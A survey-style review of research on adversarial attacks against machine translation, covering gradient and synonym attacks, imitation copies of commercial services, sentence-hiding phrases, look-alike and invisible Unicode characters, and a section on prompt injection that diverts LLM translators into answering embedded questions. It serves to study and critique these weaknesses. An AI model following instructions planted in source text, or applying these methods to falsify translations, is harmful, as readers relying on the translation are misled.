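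The estimate is rough because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a letter is a larger change. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced a letter in every word of their German test sentences, the rank correlation between the estimated and the real increase in loss was 0.61. The estimate is good enough to rank candidate changes but not to predict how much damage each will do. To make several changes, a greedy search applies the top-ranked one, computes the gradient again and repeats. A beam search keeps several altered versions at once, so it can find a change that ranks second at first but does more damage when combined with a later one.

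A search that only maximises damage tends to produce gibberish, which is hard to translate for an uninteresting reason. Most later attacks therefore add a term for similarity:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x'} \left[ A(x') + \alpha D(x, x') \right]$$

Here $A(x')$ is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of the correct translation when given the altered text $x'$. It falls as the attack does more damage. $D(x, x')$ is the distance between the original and altered texts, and $\alpha$ is the weight on that distance.

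Suppose one candidate lowers $A$ by 1.5 at a distance of 0.10, and another lowers it by 0.5 at a distance of 0.02. With $\alpha = 20$, the first changes the total by +0.5 and the second by −0.1, so the search picks the second. With $\alpha = 5$, the totals change by −1.0 and −0.4, so it picks the first. An attacker can therefore do more damage by lowering $\alpha$, which makes a success rate meaningless without some measure of how far the source text moved. $D$ is only a program's estimate of that distance, and few of these studies asked human readers whether the meaning had survived.

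### Removing or inserting a word by changing letters

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a model that translated TED talks from French, German and Czech into English and, like charCNN in the typo experiments, built each word's vector from its letters. The attack could replace, insert, delete or swap letters, but it could not produce a word already in the model's vocabulary. Changing German "Nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked), for example, was not allowed, because "naked" would then be the correct translation. This rule also excludes typos like "poison" for "poisson", which may be the most useful kind for a real attacker, since a human reader can still work out the intended word.

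The untargeted attack made one edit in every word. The model's BLEU score for French, about 37 on clean text, fell to 4.3 when the attack used the gradient to choose replacement letters and to 7.0 when it chose them at random. For inserted letters the two scores were almost equal (4.7 and 4.9), and for swaps in German and Czech the random edits did slightly more damage. With an error in every word, this model translates badly whichever letters are wrong. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that comparing attacks on such a brittle system requires giving them a more specific goal.

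One goal was to remove a chosen word from the translation, which an attacker could use to hide a name or delete a "not". The researchers measured success by comparing the translation with an ideal version missing only that word, so that an attack that garbled the whole sentence would not count.

The gradient made a large difference here. When the gradient attack removed the word from the translation of a French sentence, it needed 1.9 letter edits on average, compared with 7.7 for random edits. For Czech, the averages were 1.5 and 5.3. These averages include removals that damaged the rest of the translation. For French, the gradient attack also used about a quarter as many queries to the model. But the black-box attacker in this comparison only edited letters at random. A more capable one would adjust its edits based on the model's outputs, so the experiment probably exaggerates the advantage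 of having the parameters.

The other goal was to replace a word in the translation with a specific other word. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried this with the word that the model ranked second most likely at that point, and with much lower-ranked words. They plot the success rates against how intact the rest of the translation must be. The rate for the 100th most likely word was less than a tenth of the rate for the second.

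In one successful case, "therapist" became "psychopath". In another, "competition" became "throwaway", but the search had changed so many letters in the German word that nobody could have recognised it. The rules allowed changes to 20% of the letters in the text, and the search could make most of them in one word. Ebrahimi and colleagues didn't ask people whether they could still understand the sentences. People could probably understand most sentences with one or two changed letters, but not the heavily edited ones.

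The model is also long out of date. It was a recurrent network, a design that Transformers have since replaced, and was trained on at most 235,000 sentence pairs. Even on clean text, it mistranslated the year 1901 as 1931 and Frankfurt as France. We can therefore infer little about current translators from the numbers, although much of the later work was based on the method.

### Forcing a keyword into the translation

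A spelling checker can catch many letter edits, so later researchers replaced whole tokens. Their attacks shift each token's vector slightly in the direction that improves the objective, then replace it with the nearest vector that belongs to a real token. Most tokens stay the same, and a few change.

*Seq2Sick* (2018) used this approach for two kinds of attack. One aims for a translation that shares no words with the original translation, and the other tries to force chosen keywords into the new translation. Seq2Sick searched for the nearest token among the translation model's own vectors, where neighbours don't necessarily have similar meanings. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023) instead measured similarity with vectors from a language model. They also inserted the keyword at the position in the translation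 where it was closest to being the model's first choice.

They attacked Marian models, small NMT models that each handle one language pair, using 1,000 English news sentences for French and another 1,000 for German. The keyword was either "war" ("guerre" or "Krieg") or a word that the model had ranked second, tenth or hundredth at a favourable position. Similarity in the table is how closely the altered English sentences matched the originals, as scored by an automatic sentence encoder and averaged over successful attacks. The maximum score is 1.

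| Keyword | Translation into | Success, keyword attack | Success, Seq2Sick | Similarity, keyword attack | Similarity, Seq2Sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "war" | French | 99.3% | 86.7% | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| "war" | German | 83.8% | 27.4% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 2nd most likely | French | 76.1% | 69.3% | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 2nd most likely | German | 78.6% | 68.7% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 100th most likely | French | 85.5% | 61.9% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
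| 100th most likely | German | 80.8% | 62.6% | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The new attack put the keyword into the translation for more than 75% of the sentences in every test. It succeeded more often with the hundredth most likely word than with the second, whereas Ebrahimi and colleagues had found the opposite by a wide margin. The similarity scores suggest that this happened because the search changed more of the source text to reach the less likely words, and the program retried failed attempts with a smaller $\alpha$. An attack also counted as successful whenever the keyword appeared, even if the rest of the translation had changed.

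More seriously, this way of counting ignores whether the altered source text now contains the keyword itself. In one of Sadrizadeh and colleagues' examples, Seq2Sick got the keyword "programme" into the translation by putting "Programs" into the English sentence, which the model then translated correctly. The same could happen with "war", so the 99.3% doesn't show how many French translations mention a war that the English sentence doesn't.

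Their own attack did better on that sentence, which is about a rescue package. It replaced the last word, "bureaucracy", with a cut-off form of "workforce". The model then changed its translation of a phrase the attack hadn't touched, from the French for "rescue plan" to the French for "rescue programme". The two phrases mean much the same thing, but a reader of the English would notice that "bureaucracy" had become a misspelt "workforce". The example therefore fails the criterion that an attack must destroy more meaning in the translation than in the source. No human judged whether the other sentences had kept their meaning, and a sentence encoder can give a high score to two sentences that differ in one crucial word.

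### TransFool

Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *TransFool*, went back to untargeted attacks and added a third term to the objective:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x'} \left[ A(x') + \alpha D(x, x') + \beta F(x') \right]$$

$F(x')$ is high when a language model assigns the altered text a low probability, which steers the search toward fluent sentences. An attack counted as successful if the translation's BLEU score fell below half its original value. For English to French, TransFool succeeded on 69% of the sentences with a Marian model and 61% with mBART50, a multilingual NMT model. On the Marian model, a word-replacement attack by Michel and colleagues succeeded on 37%, and a version of Seq2Sick that the TransFool researchers had adapted to this goal succeeded on 27%. TransFool changed about 14% of the tokens.

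This is the one gradient attack here for which people did judge the meaning of the source text. Annotators compared original and altered English sentences, drawn from a sample of 90, and rated their similarity from 0 to 100. TransFool's average was 67.8, higher than those of the other two attacks. According to the rating guide, this means that the sentences are roughly equivalent but may differ in some details. (The researchers discarded sentences on which the two annotators differed by 30 points or more.)

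The details that TransFool changes are often the main point of a sentence. In one example it replaced "Oregon" with "Quebec", and in another it changed an "outdated" system to a "clearer" one. In a notice from an international organisation, it changed a woman's title to "Mr" and altered her room and fax numbers, and mBART50 translated the new details accurately into Chinese. Such a translation still gets a lower BLEU score, because the reference translation contains the original details.

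Sadrizadeh and colleagues anticipated this objection. In the Oregon example, the French translation also lost the words "the most eager", which the attack hadn't changed, so the model had made a real mistake. To separate such mistakes from changes that the model had carried over from the input, they translated the French back into English and compared the result with the English input. The similarity on BLEURT, a score trained on human ratings, was 0.81 for the original sentences and 0.73 for the altered ones. The attack therefore made the model less accurate, but by much less than the average 57% fall in BLEU suggests. Annotators also rated the old reference translation as a better match for the altered English than the model's new translation, which again points to real mistakes.

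TransFool meets the success criterion on average if the same metric scores both the source texts and the translations. In a run that used BLEURT for both, source similarity was 0.64 and translation quality dropped from 0.73 to 0.32, a relative loss of 0.56. Similarity and relative loss add up to 1.20, above the threshold of 1, so the translations lost more than the source texts did, although the source texts also lost a good deal.

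The researchers also used a Marian model to alter English sentences, then ran them through Google Translate. For French, TransFool succeeded with 67.8% of the sentences and changed about a fifth of the words. When they used the English–French model to alter sentences for translation into German, it succeeded with 67.4%. They concluded that different translation systems share the same weaknesses.

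Another possible explanation is that the attacks changed the meaning of the source sentences. If an attack changes a name or a number, every competent translator will carry the change over, and the translation's BLEU score against the old reference will fall. All three attacks had similar success rates on Google Translate and on Marian: 68% and 69% for TransFool, 37% on both for the attack by Michel and colleagues, and 23% and 27% for Seq2Sick. If the attacks had mainly exploited peculiarities of the Marian model, their success rates would probably have dropped more on Google Translate. The researchers did their back-translation comparison only on Marian, so the Google Translate result doesn't show how often the service made a real mistake.

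Neither the Marian models nor mBART50 is a good stand-in for an LLM translator. Marian models are similar in kind to OPUS, which was by far the most fragile system in the typo experiments, and mBART50 dates from 2020.

### Shifting the tone of a translation

A manipulator may only need to change a translation's tone, rather than make a particular word appear, so that a lukewarm hotel review reads as enthusiastic or a harmless post as hostile. In *Sentiment Perception Adversarial Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems*, Raina and Gales (2023) tried to change how positive or negative a translation sounds without changing the tone of the source text.

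Their attack replaces words with synonyms and doesn't need a gradient. To find out which words matter, the program deletes each word $w$ in turn and measures how the sentiment of the translation changes:

$$\text{saliency}(w) = \left| \phi(T(x_{-w})) - \phi(T(x)) \right|$$

$T$ is the translation model, $x_{-w}$ is the source text without the word $w$, and $\phi$ is the score of a sentiment classifier, which rates text as positive or negative. The method then replaces the words with the highest saliency. Since the formula uses only the model's translations, the method would in principle also work as a black-box attack.

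Raina and Gales tested it on models that Facebook's research lab entered in WMT 2019. For German to English, the attack could raise the share of translations that the classifier rated positive, or the share it rated negative, by more than 30%, depending on the goal. For Russian to English, the increase stayed below 20%. People agreed with the classifier's rating on 89% of the attacked translations from German and 87% of those from Russian, only slightly less often than for ordinary translations.

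For each language direction, volunteers also saw 50 original and 50 altered source texts in random order and tried to spot the altered ones. They were right 49 to 54% of the time, which is no better than guessing. In a second test with 50 pairs per direction, they judged the sentiment of the source text unchanged in all the English pairs, 98% of the Russian ones and 96% of the German ones.

These are the best results of this kind in any of the studies, but they don't establish that the altered sentences kept their meaning. The volunteers judged sentiment, which can stay the same when a sentence's content changes. Both examples that Raina and Gales print have this problem. In the Russian one, the alteration adds a phrase meaning "for the good of" to a sentence about a treaty that opens Skopje's path to NATO and the EU. In the English translation, Skopje then benefits NATO, which is roughly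 what the altered Russian says.

In the German example, the program replaced the word for a decisive moment in a football match with "Beschluss", which normally means a formal resolution, and left the article in the wrong gender. A native speaker would notice these errors. The volunteers worked partly from Google's English translations of the German and Russian texts, which may have hidden such errors from them. The test is worth repeating with native readers and with newer translation systems, since LLMs have largely replaced NMT models of this type in the WMT rankings.

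### Rewriting text so that it is hard to translate

*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) uses the same search methods to make harder test material. The best systems now score so highly on standard test sets that the sets barely distinguish between them, and harder texts would help. The paper describes Adversarial Translation Optimization (ATO), a program that makes existing texts harder to translate.

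ATO uses the gradient of Sentinel, a model that predicts translation quality from the source text alone, so it doesn't need access to any translator. A beam search first replaces tokens to make the predicted quality as low as possible while giving some weight to grammar, which usually produces nonsense. A second phase replaces more tokens until the text scores as fluent again under a language model.

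Kalikman and colleagues altered 200 short texts and translated the altered versions into German, Spanish, Russian, Czech and Icelandic with three models: NLLB, Google's open model TranslateGemma and the commercial LLM Gemini 3 Flash. The average xCOMET score fell from 0.93 for the original texts to 0.82. The drop was 0.13 for NLLB, 0.11 for Gemini and 0.09 for TranslateGemma, so the weakness is not limited to old models. It was smallest for German, at 0.07, and between 0.12 and 0.14 for Czech, Russian and Icelandic. By comparison, paraphrasing the texts lowered the average score to 0.88, and asking an LLM to replace two words with harder ones lowered it to 0.86.

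xCOMET compared each translation with the rewritten text, so these drops, unlike some of TransFool's, don't come from correctly translated changes. But ATO isn't designed to keep the original message. One text began as a report that the Iraq Study Group had presented its findings at noon and ended as a sentence about an odd old man who insulted someone called Marta at the market. The experiment shows that a program can generate text that is difficult for strong translators, which is useful for testing them, but it provides no evidence that anyone can make a translator misreport a given message.

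The rewritten texts weren't very natural either. On a scale from 1 to 5, human raters scored their grammar at 2.4, compared with 4.0 for the originals, and their plausibility at 2.8, compared with 4.4. Perplexity, the usual automatic measure of fluency, hardly changed (68.5 against 69.3), but a good score was to be expected because the second phase had optimised it. TransFool used a language model in much the same way, and human annotators gave its altered sentences only 66.4 out of 100 for fluency.

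Human raters found less damage in the translations than xCOMET scores suggested. Their average rating of NLLB's output fell from 3.8 to 3.4, with overlapping margins of error. When NLLB failed, it often left out a word that didn't fit the context or replaced an odd phrase with something sensible. It turned a garbled clause in which methods "mince to people" with diabetes into fluent German about methods that don't help them. It also left out one whole sentence. Someone who reads only the translation would probably not notice these errors.

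Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) got more natural text by training an LLM to do the rewriting (*Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*). The LLM writes several versions of a text, and the training rewards those that two NMT models, NLLB and one from the OPUS family, translate badly into Italian. It also rewards correct grammar and a length and meaning similar to the original's. The trained LLM's rewrites lowered the average CometKiwi score of the translations from 0.63 to 0.48, while the average was 0.64 when the same LLM did the rewriting without this training. Human raters confirmed a substantial drop in quality for English-to-German translation, and found the rewrites only moderately less natural than the originals.

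However, any rewrite above a fixed similarity threshold got the full reward for preserving meaning, because rewarding closer matches had led the LLM to make only minimal edits. The rewrites may therefore differ slightly in meaning from the originals. A lower score also doesn't show what wrong meaning, if any, a reader would take from the translation.

The phrases that the trained LLM overused may be more useful to a manipulator than its scores. "Low key", "real deal" and "dead set" became some of the most common word pairs in its rewrites, and with more training its output collapsed into repeating the word "high". Zogaj and colleagues suggest that these overused phrases may point to weaknesses in the translation models, though they didn't investigate this. If they are right, a writer could make a text harder to translate just by using ordinary English idioms, which no spelling checker would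 flag and few readers would find suspicious.

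## Attacks tested on commercial translation services

Gradient attacks need a model's parameters, which companies such as Google and DeepL keep private. Researchers have worked around this by training copies of services and attacking the copies, using a service's own translations to guide a search, and altering the codes that computers use to store letters. The last method requires little knowledge of the model.

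### Copying a service in order to attack it

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, copied the English–German translators of Google, Microsoft's Bing and the translation company Systran. They had the services translate about 4.5 million English sentences into German and trained a Transformer on the results. This gave them an *imitation model* of each service, with parameters they could read. They estimated that the queries could cost as little as $10.

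The copies scored nearly as well as the originals. On a standard set of news sentences, Google scored 32.0 BLEU and its copy 31.5, Bing scored 32.9 and its copy 32.4, and Systran scored 27.8 and its copy 27.6. A copy of Google's Nepali–English translator came within 0.1 BLEU of the original.

An attacker also needs the copy to make the same mistakes as the original. Wallace and colleagues tested this in a simulation with their own German–English model, where the copy's translations scored 69.7 BLEU against the original's. Two models trained on identical data from different random starting points scored only 62.1 against each other, so imitating a model's output produced a closer match than training on the same data.

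They then ran two gradient attacks on the copies and tried the results on the real services in April 2020, using 200 news sentences. One attack picked a word in the German translation and changed the English until the model output that word's antonym. The other replaced English words with nonsense for as long as the German stayed the same, so the model translated gibberish into a fluent sentence. An attacker could use this to make a service translate gibberish into a threat.

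| Attack | Service | Success on the copy | Share of those that worked on the service | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 19% |
| Antonym | Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 10% |
| Antonym | Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 18% |
| Nonsense | Google | 88.0% | 17.5% | 15% |
| Nonsense | Bing | 90.5% | 14.5% | 13% |
| Nonsense | Systran | 91.0% | 11.0% | 10% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. An attacker with a long text may need only one sentence to go wrong, so even an overall rate of 19% can be enough. If each of ten sentences has an independent 19% chance, the chance that at least one attack works is $1 - 0.81^{10}$, or about 88%. At Bing's 10%, it is about 65%.

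In one example, Wallace and colleagues raised a temperature in a cry for help from 100 to 102 degrees Fahrenheit, and Google's German translation gave it as 22 °C, a mild temperature. A reader of the English would hardly notice the edit. However, they chose this example by hand, and nobody judged whether the 200 altered sentences had kept their meaning. The antonym attack changed 10 to 13% of the tokens, or two or three in a 20-token sentence, which is enough to reverse its meaning. The program could not insert the target word or its synonyms, so these results avoid the worst flaw of the keyword attacks on Marian models. Even so, the antonym rates probably overstate how often the services mistranslated.

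When Wallace and colleagues built attacks on an ordinary model trained on public data, 8.8% worked on Google. Attacks built on the imitation model worked about twice as often.

### Altering translations to spoil the copy

Wallace and colleagues also proposed a defence. The service generates 100 alternative translations for each request, discards those that differ too much from its normal output, and sends the customer the one that would most mislead a copy in training. Let $g$ be the gradient that a copy would compute from the normal translation, and $\tilde{g}$ the gradient from an alternative. The service picks the alternative with the lowest cosine similarity,

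$$\cos(g, \tilde{g}) = \frac{g \cdot \tilde{g}}{\lVert g \rVert \, \lVert \tilde{g} \rVert}$$

because a low value means that training on this translation pushes the copy's parameters in a different direction. The service doesn't know the copy's parameters, so it estimates the gradients with ten saved versions of a translation model.

In a simulation, one setting of the defence lowered the copy's score from 34.5 to 32.7 BLEU and the service's own score from 34.6 to 33.8. Without the defence, 38% of the nonsense attacks built on the copy also worked on the original. The defence reduced this to between 27 and 32.5%, depending on how different the alternatives could be. Even without copying, 11.5% of attacks transferred between two models trained on separate halves of the data. At best, the defence therefore removed about two-fifths of the advantage that copying gives.

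That is a modest gain given the drawbacks. Every customer gets slightly worse translations, and the service has to generate and analyse 100 candidates per request. The alternatives can also change the meaning, as in a printed example where one of them turns "other places" into "another place". The defence also doesn't fix the translator's weaknesses, so it can't stop an attacker who finds them by querying the service directly.

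### How often attacks transfer between models

An attacker who can't copy a service can build examples on a public model and hope they also work on the service. *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation Using Paraphrase* (Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues, 2022), from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, tested this approach on eight downloadable models rather than live services. The tests imposed the limits an outsider faces with a commercial service. The attacker had no access to the models' parameters and, in the hardest condition, no reference translations.

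Without a human reference translation, an attacker can tell that a machine translation has changed but not whether it has become worse. Most earlier researchers used the same reference translations to build and grade their attacks, which gives the attacker information that would be slow and expensive to get in practice.

Merkhofer and colleagues took 1,418 English news sentences and generated up to 1,000 paraphrases of each. A program then chose the paraphrase of each sentence that best combined a small change in the English with a large change in the translation. They scored the results with Michel and colleagues' formula, under which an attack succeeds if it destroys more of the translation than of the source text ($S > 1$).

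The formula compares chrF scores across languages, but these aren't on the same scale. Two English sentences about a medical study had a chrF similarity of 0.89, while Chinese versions of the same sentences scored 0.24. To correct for this, the researchers scored random pairs of text fragments in each language and treated scores of equal rank as equivalent.

For all eight models, attacks succeeded on average against the model used to build them. Testing each set of attacks on the other seven models gave 56 combinations. The attacks succeeded in 16 of these with reference translations and in 2 without them. Before the scales were corrected, the counts were 31 and 9, so much of the apparent transfer had come from the scoring.

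The figure of 2 in 56 counts combinations of models whose average score passed the threshold, but 35% of the individual sentences that attackers transferred without references passed. A bad average matters little to an attacker who can judge the translations, because they can try many sentences on the live service and keep those that work. Combining models also helped, with attacks built on seven models succeeding against the eighth in 4 of 8 cases without references and 7 of 8 with them.

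In one extreme failure, the paraphraser added a stray apostrophe and s to a long sentence about *The Times*, and a German model replaced the whole sentence with the claim that *The Times* is an American actress.

### Making a service leave out a sentence

An omission may be more useful to a manipulator than a wrong word, since a reader of the translation sees nothing odd. Wallace and colleagues searched for a phrase that would make Bing drop whatever followed it in any English text. They wrote 100 test sentences and inserted the phrase before the ending of each one. Bing left out both the phrase and the ending in 76 of the German translations. But anyone who reads the English will notice the phrase, which is a jumble of words and fragments.

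A similar search on Systran was for a phrase that would ruin the whole translation. With the best phrase added to the end of the input, Systran's translations had almost nothing in common with its earlier ones (5.5 BLEU against them). Adding the same number of random tokens left the score at about 60, so the damage came from the particular phrase rather than from the extra text.

In *NMT-Obfuscator Attack*, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) tried to hide a sentence without using jumbled text. Their program joins two English sentences with a single word, chosen so that the translation model translates the first and leaves out the second. It uses the gradient to find 20 candidate words, then uses a language model to pick the one that fits most naturally. In one example, the word is an ordinary conjunction and the English reads almost normally.

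The paper gives only one example of an attack on a commercial service. DeepL translated a sentence about horse meat in beef products into French and left out an added statement that changed the message. This shows that DeepL could fail in this way at the time, but the paper doesn't report how many attempts failed, so the success rate is unknown.

The success rates come from tests on open models, using 3,003 news sentences and five added sentences, such as an admission of planting a bomb. On average, the attack worked in 76% of cases with a Marian model for French, 50% with one for German, and 71% with mBART50 for French. The longest added sentence was the hardest to hide and succeeded only 14% of the time in German. A version of the phrase attack on Bing, adapted to the same task, did equally well but made the English much less natural, with a perplexity of 194 against 105 for the French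 Marian model.

The definition of success is rather generous, because the new translation could differ from the original by up to five tokens, and the shortest added sentences are about that long in translation. Some "hidden" sentences may therefore have appeared in full. This can't have been typical, because the translations before and after the attack had an average BLEU similarity of at least 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody asked human readers whether the joined sentences seemed natural.

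### Characters that look the same but have different codes

The attacks described so far leave visible traces in the source text. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) presents attacks that avoid this by exploiting the difference between how a screen displays text and how a translation system processes it.

A computer stores each character as a number and displays it by looking up the corresponding shape in a font. People read the shapes, but the tokenizer works directly from the numbers. Most fonts draw the Latin letter a (number 97) and the Cyrillic letter а (number 1072) identically, yet to a tokenizer they are as different as a and q.

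The simplified tokenizer merges "night" into one token, but two kinds of change can split the word while a reader still sees "night". If the i is a look-alike from another alphabet, the tokenizer still produces "ght", but the next merge requires a Latin i, so the word becomes three tokens. An invisible character between the g and the h blocks every merge and leaves six tokens, one of which may never have appeared in the model's training data.

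Boucher and colleagues tested four kinds of change: look-alike characters, invisible characters, control characters that reverse the display order of text, and extra letters followed by backspaces. The control characters exist to support Arabic and Hebrew, which run from right to left. The backspaces remove the extra letters from the screen, but the translator still receives them. This method is harder to use because text copied from a screen usually doesn't include the deleted letters.

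Reversing the display order can produce errors useful to a criminal. In one English–French example, the screen shows an instruction to send money to a numbered account, but the computer stores the digits in the opposite order. The French translation is fluent and correct except that it gives the account number in its stored order.

The researchers ran their main translation test on 500 sentences, using an open English–French model from Facebook. For each sentence, a program kept 32 candidate changes, combined the better ones over ten rounds, and selected the one that moved the translation furthest from the original. The program needed only the model's output. In this and the other language tasks they tested, such as detecting abusive posts, one hidden change significantly lowered performance, and three made most models practically useless.

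Smaller case studies also covered Google Translate and Microsoft's translation service, where cost limited the number of queries. Every system tested, commercial or open, was vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of change. In Google's English–Russian translator, one look-alike letter in "PayPal" changed the translation to the Russian word for "dad".

These attacks preserve meaning much more clearly than the word replacements do, because the original and altered texts are the same to a human reader. The source similarity in the formula is therefore 1, and any loss of translation quality counts as a success. A program that compares the stored characters would compute a lower similarity. Boucher and colleagues suggest that a government could use these attacks to hide incitement from a social network's moderators who rely on machine translation because they can't read the language.

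The method only works while the text stays in digital form, because retyping it, or printing and scanning it, restores ordinary characters. A program can also find or replace the hidden characters before translation. These characters are harder to pass off as accidental than a typo. Persian spelling and some emoji use invisible characters legitimately, but a Cyrillic letter in the middle of an English word is unlikely to be a typing mistake.

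Criminals were using invisible characters before anyone tested them on machine translators. According to *Fall of Giants* (2021), the security company Avanan discovered in 2018 that phishers were putting these characters into links to get past Microsoft Office 365's filters.

### Nonsense that becomes English

In *Translate your gibberish*, Chertkov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2023) looked for meaningless strings of seven Russian letters that DeepL, Google or the Russian company Yandex would translate into real English words. There are $33^7$ such strings, or about 43 billion, and the researchers limited themselves to 1,000 queries per service. Their search method proposes a batch of strings, scores the translations and makes the next batch more like the best ones. A string scores well if GPT-2 assigns a low probability to the Russian and a high probability to the English.

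Of the 33 best-scoring nonsense strings for each service, Google translated about 30 into recognisable words or names, Yandex 16 and DeepL 13. The services transliterated most of the rest into the Latin alphabet, which is a reasonable response to words that don't exist. Eleven of Google's translations were "Kommersant", the name of a Russian newspaper. All eleven strings begin with the hard sign, a letter that the newspaper uses as its emblem but that no ordinary Russian word begins with. This suggests the model had learned a real association between the letter and the newspaper, and applied it where nothing else fitted.

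Combining seven strings sometimes produced whole phrases. DeepL's best result was "Greetings from the Greetings Department of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs". The researchers picked three phrases per service by hand and acknowledge that most combinations were less expressive.

These strings would be of little use to a manipulator, because a Russian reader would see that they are nonsense and couldn't be misled about their meaning. Chertkov and colleagues acknowledge that the strings aren't adversarial examples on their own. Their last experiment is more relevant. They strung together 49 nonsense words and had DeepL translate them into English and then back into Russian. In the four cases they print, the final Russian text was either a short unrelated phrase or blank. They found this failure only with DeepL. A blank translation of an English text is a real failure, but a user would easily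 notice it.

### Source text that an LLM takes as an instruction

LLM translators are vulnerable to *prompt injection*, a weakness that purpose-built NMT models largely lack. Nothing reliably separates the instruction to translate from the source text, so if the source text contains an instruction, the model may follow it instead of translating it. This attack requires neither misspellings nor ambiguous syntax.

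In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) tested prompt injection attacks on the systems in the 2024 WMT comparison, in all its language pairs. The source texts were questions, some alone and others with added text designed to make the system answer the question instead of translating it. One version directly instructed the system to answer. Another imitated the end of a finished translation and the start of a new task. Others added a worked example or put everything in a data format that programs use to exchange messages.

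The researchers had GPT-4o mini label each output as a translation, an answer or something else. They also checked whether the output ended in a question mark, as a translated question should. The table gives results for the first two versions, averaged over language pairs.

| Type of system | Question alone: labelled as an answer | Direct instruction: labelled as an answer | Direct instruction: ends in a question mark | Imitated new task: labelled as an answer | Imitated new task: ends in a question mark |
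|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General LLMs | 6% | 46% | 62% | 39% | 84% |
| LLMs tuned for translation | 6% | 26% | 95% | 31% | 92% |
| Other submitted systems | 6% | 22% | 72% | 30% | 59% |
| Commercial services | 7% | 14% | 94% | 32% | 92% |

General LLMs were the easiest to divert with a direct instruction. The two measures roughly agree for these models, with 46% of outputs labelled as answers and 38% lacking a question mark. The commercial services, four unnamed online systems, were the most resistant.

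The label "answer" looks unreliable elsewhere in the table. With the imitated new task, it applies to 32% of the services' outputs, yet 92% of those outputs end in a question mark. Most of the outputs labelled answers were therefore probably translations with some oddity, such as a part left in English. Even for questions without any added text, the program labelled 6 or 7% of the outputs answers. The services' 14% rate of answers under a direct instruction is thus only seven points above the error rate on ordinary text.

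The data format mostly disrupted translation without getting the systems to answer the questions. Between 6 and 22% of the outputs counted as answers, and many others were neither answers nor translations. Systems that translated ordinary questions better tended to resist the attacks better, but the relationship was weak and explained about 14% of the variation between systems.

For two of the language pairs, Czech to Ukrainian and Japanese to Chinese, the researchers could compare injections in the expected source language with injections in English. The commercial services did worse with English, particularly in the data format. Mainly, their output was less often in the right language, while the share of answers barely changed. This looks more like trouble with an unexpected source language than a successful attack.

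The test measures only whether a system answers a question instead of translating it. Readers can easily notice that failure, and anyone who can read the source will see the added instruction. A manipulator would rather have the model mistranslate only one name or one "not", which the test doesn't cover. The general LLMs tested, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, are at least two years old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current models.

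### Vendor responses and retests

Wallace and colleagues reported their attacks to Google, Bing and Systran and sent them the proposed defence. The best record of how companies responded to such a report is Boucher's doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024), which covers the hidden characters. Boucher writes that his group informed the affected companies, and that more than two years later they had made "virtually no changes". The exception was Google, whose translator by then appeared to resist look-alike letters and invisible characters, though characters that reverse the display order still worked. Boucher submitted the thesis in December 2023, so it describes the services as they were nearly three years ago.

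Boucher got a very different response when he used similar control characters to disguise malicious program code. After a 99-day coordinated disclosure, the makers of dozens of compilers, code editors and code repositories issued patches. He offers several explanations for the difference, including the cost of retraining a large model and a tendency for security teams and language-technology teams to leave such problems to each other. The second is more convincing than the first, because a filter in front of the tokenizer would remove the characters without any change to the model.

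Companies also change their services without announcing it, which can make an attack fail for reasons unrelated to security. Chertkov and colleagues could reproduce their DeepL and Yandex results in an ordinary browser when they wrote their paper, but most of their Google results depended on an older browser that loaded an older version of the translator. In 2024, Sadrizadeh and colleagues tested a version of the Bing phrase attack on Marian and mBART50, so their results don't show whether Bing is still vulnerable.

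Model updates also affect a user who wants a false machine translation on record. If the company updates its model before anyone checks the translation, running the text again may produce a correct version and expose the false one. But the update may also leave an honest user unable to prove that the service made the mistake, unless someone saved the output, the date and the exact source text, including hidden characters.

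## How translators handle sentences with two grammatical readings

Spelling checkers and character filters can't detect structural ambiguity, and the translation may accurately render the reading that the writer didn't intend.

### Four types of structural ambiguity

In "I saw the child with a telescope", the phrase "with a telescope" can attach to the verb, meaning the speaker looked through the telescope, or to the noun, meaning the child had it. This is an ambiguity of *prepositional phrase attachment*. Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* that "saw the child with a bag" has the same structure but only one sensible reading, because nobody uses a bag to see. A translator therefore has to know what telescopes and bags are used for, as well as the grammar.

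*Coordination* is ambiguous when a word could apply to one or both of the things that "and" joins. In "old men and women", the women may or may not be old. *Relative clause attachment* is ambiguous when a clause could describe either of two nouns. In "the daughter of the lawyer who lives in Rome", the person who lives in Rome could be the daughter or the lawyer.

Noun compounds are ambiguous because English puts the words side by side without showing how they group. A "small pet shop" can be either a small shop that sells pets or a shop for small pets. Three words can group in two ways, four words in five ways and five words in 14, although most of these groupings usually make no sense.

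### One sentence in German and Chinese

The target language determines whether the translator has to choose between the readings. In German, the telescope sentence becomes "Ich habe das Kind mit einem Fernrohr gesehen", which has the same two readings as the English.

Chinese has no equally natural sentence with both readings. It normally puts the instrument before the verb and the description of a noun before the noun, so the telescope ends up in a different place depending on who had it:

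- 我用望远镜看见了那个孩子 (I saw the child by using a telescope)
- 我看见了那个带着望远镜的孩子 (I saw the child who was carrying a telescope)

Suppose the sentence comes from a witness statement about a stolen telescope. A German investigator can see that the statement is unclear and ask the witness who had the telescope. A Chinese investigator who gets the second translation reads that the child had it, which the witness may never have claimed, and can't tell from the Chinese that the original was unclear. Even if the translator guessed correctly, the translation is more definite than the source text.

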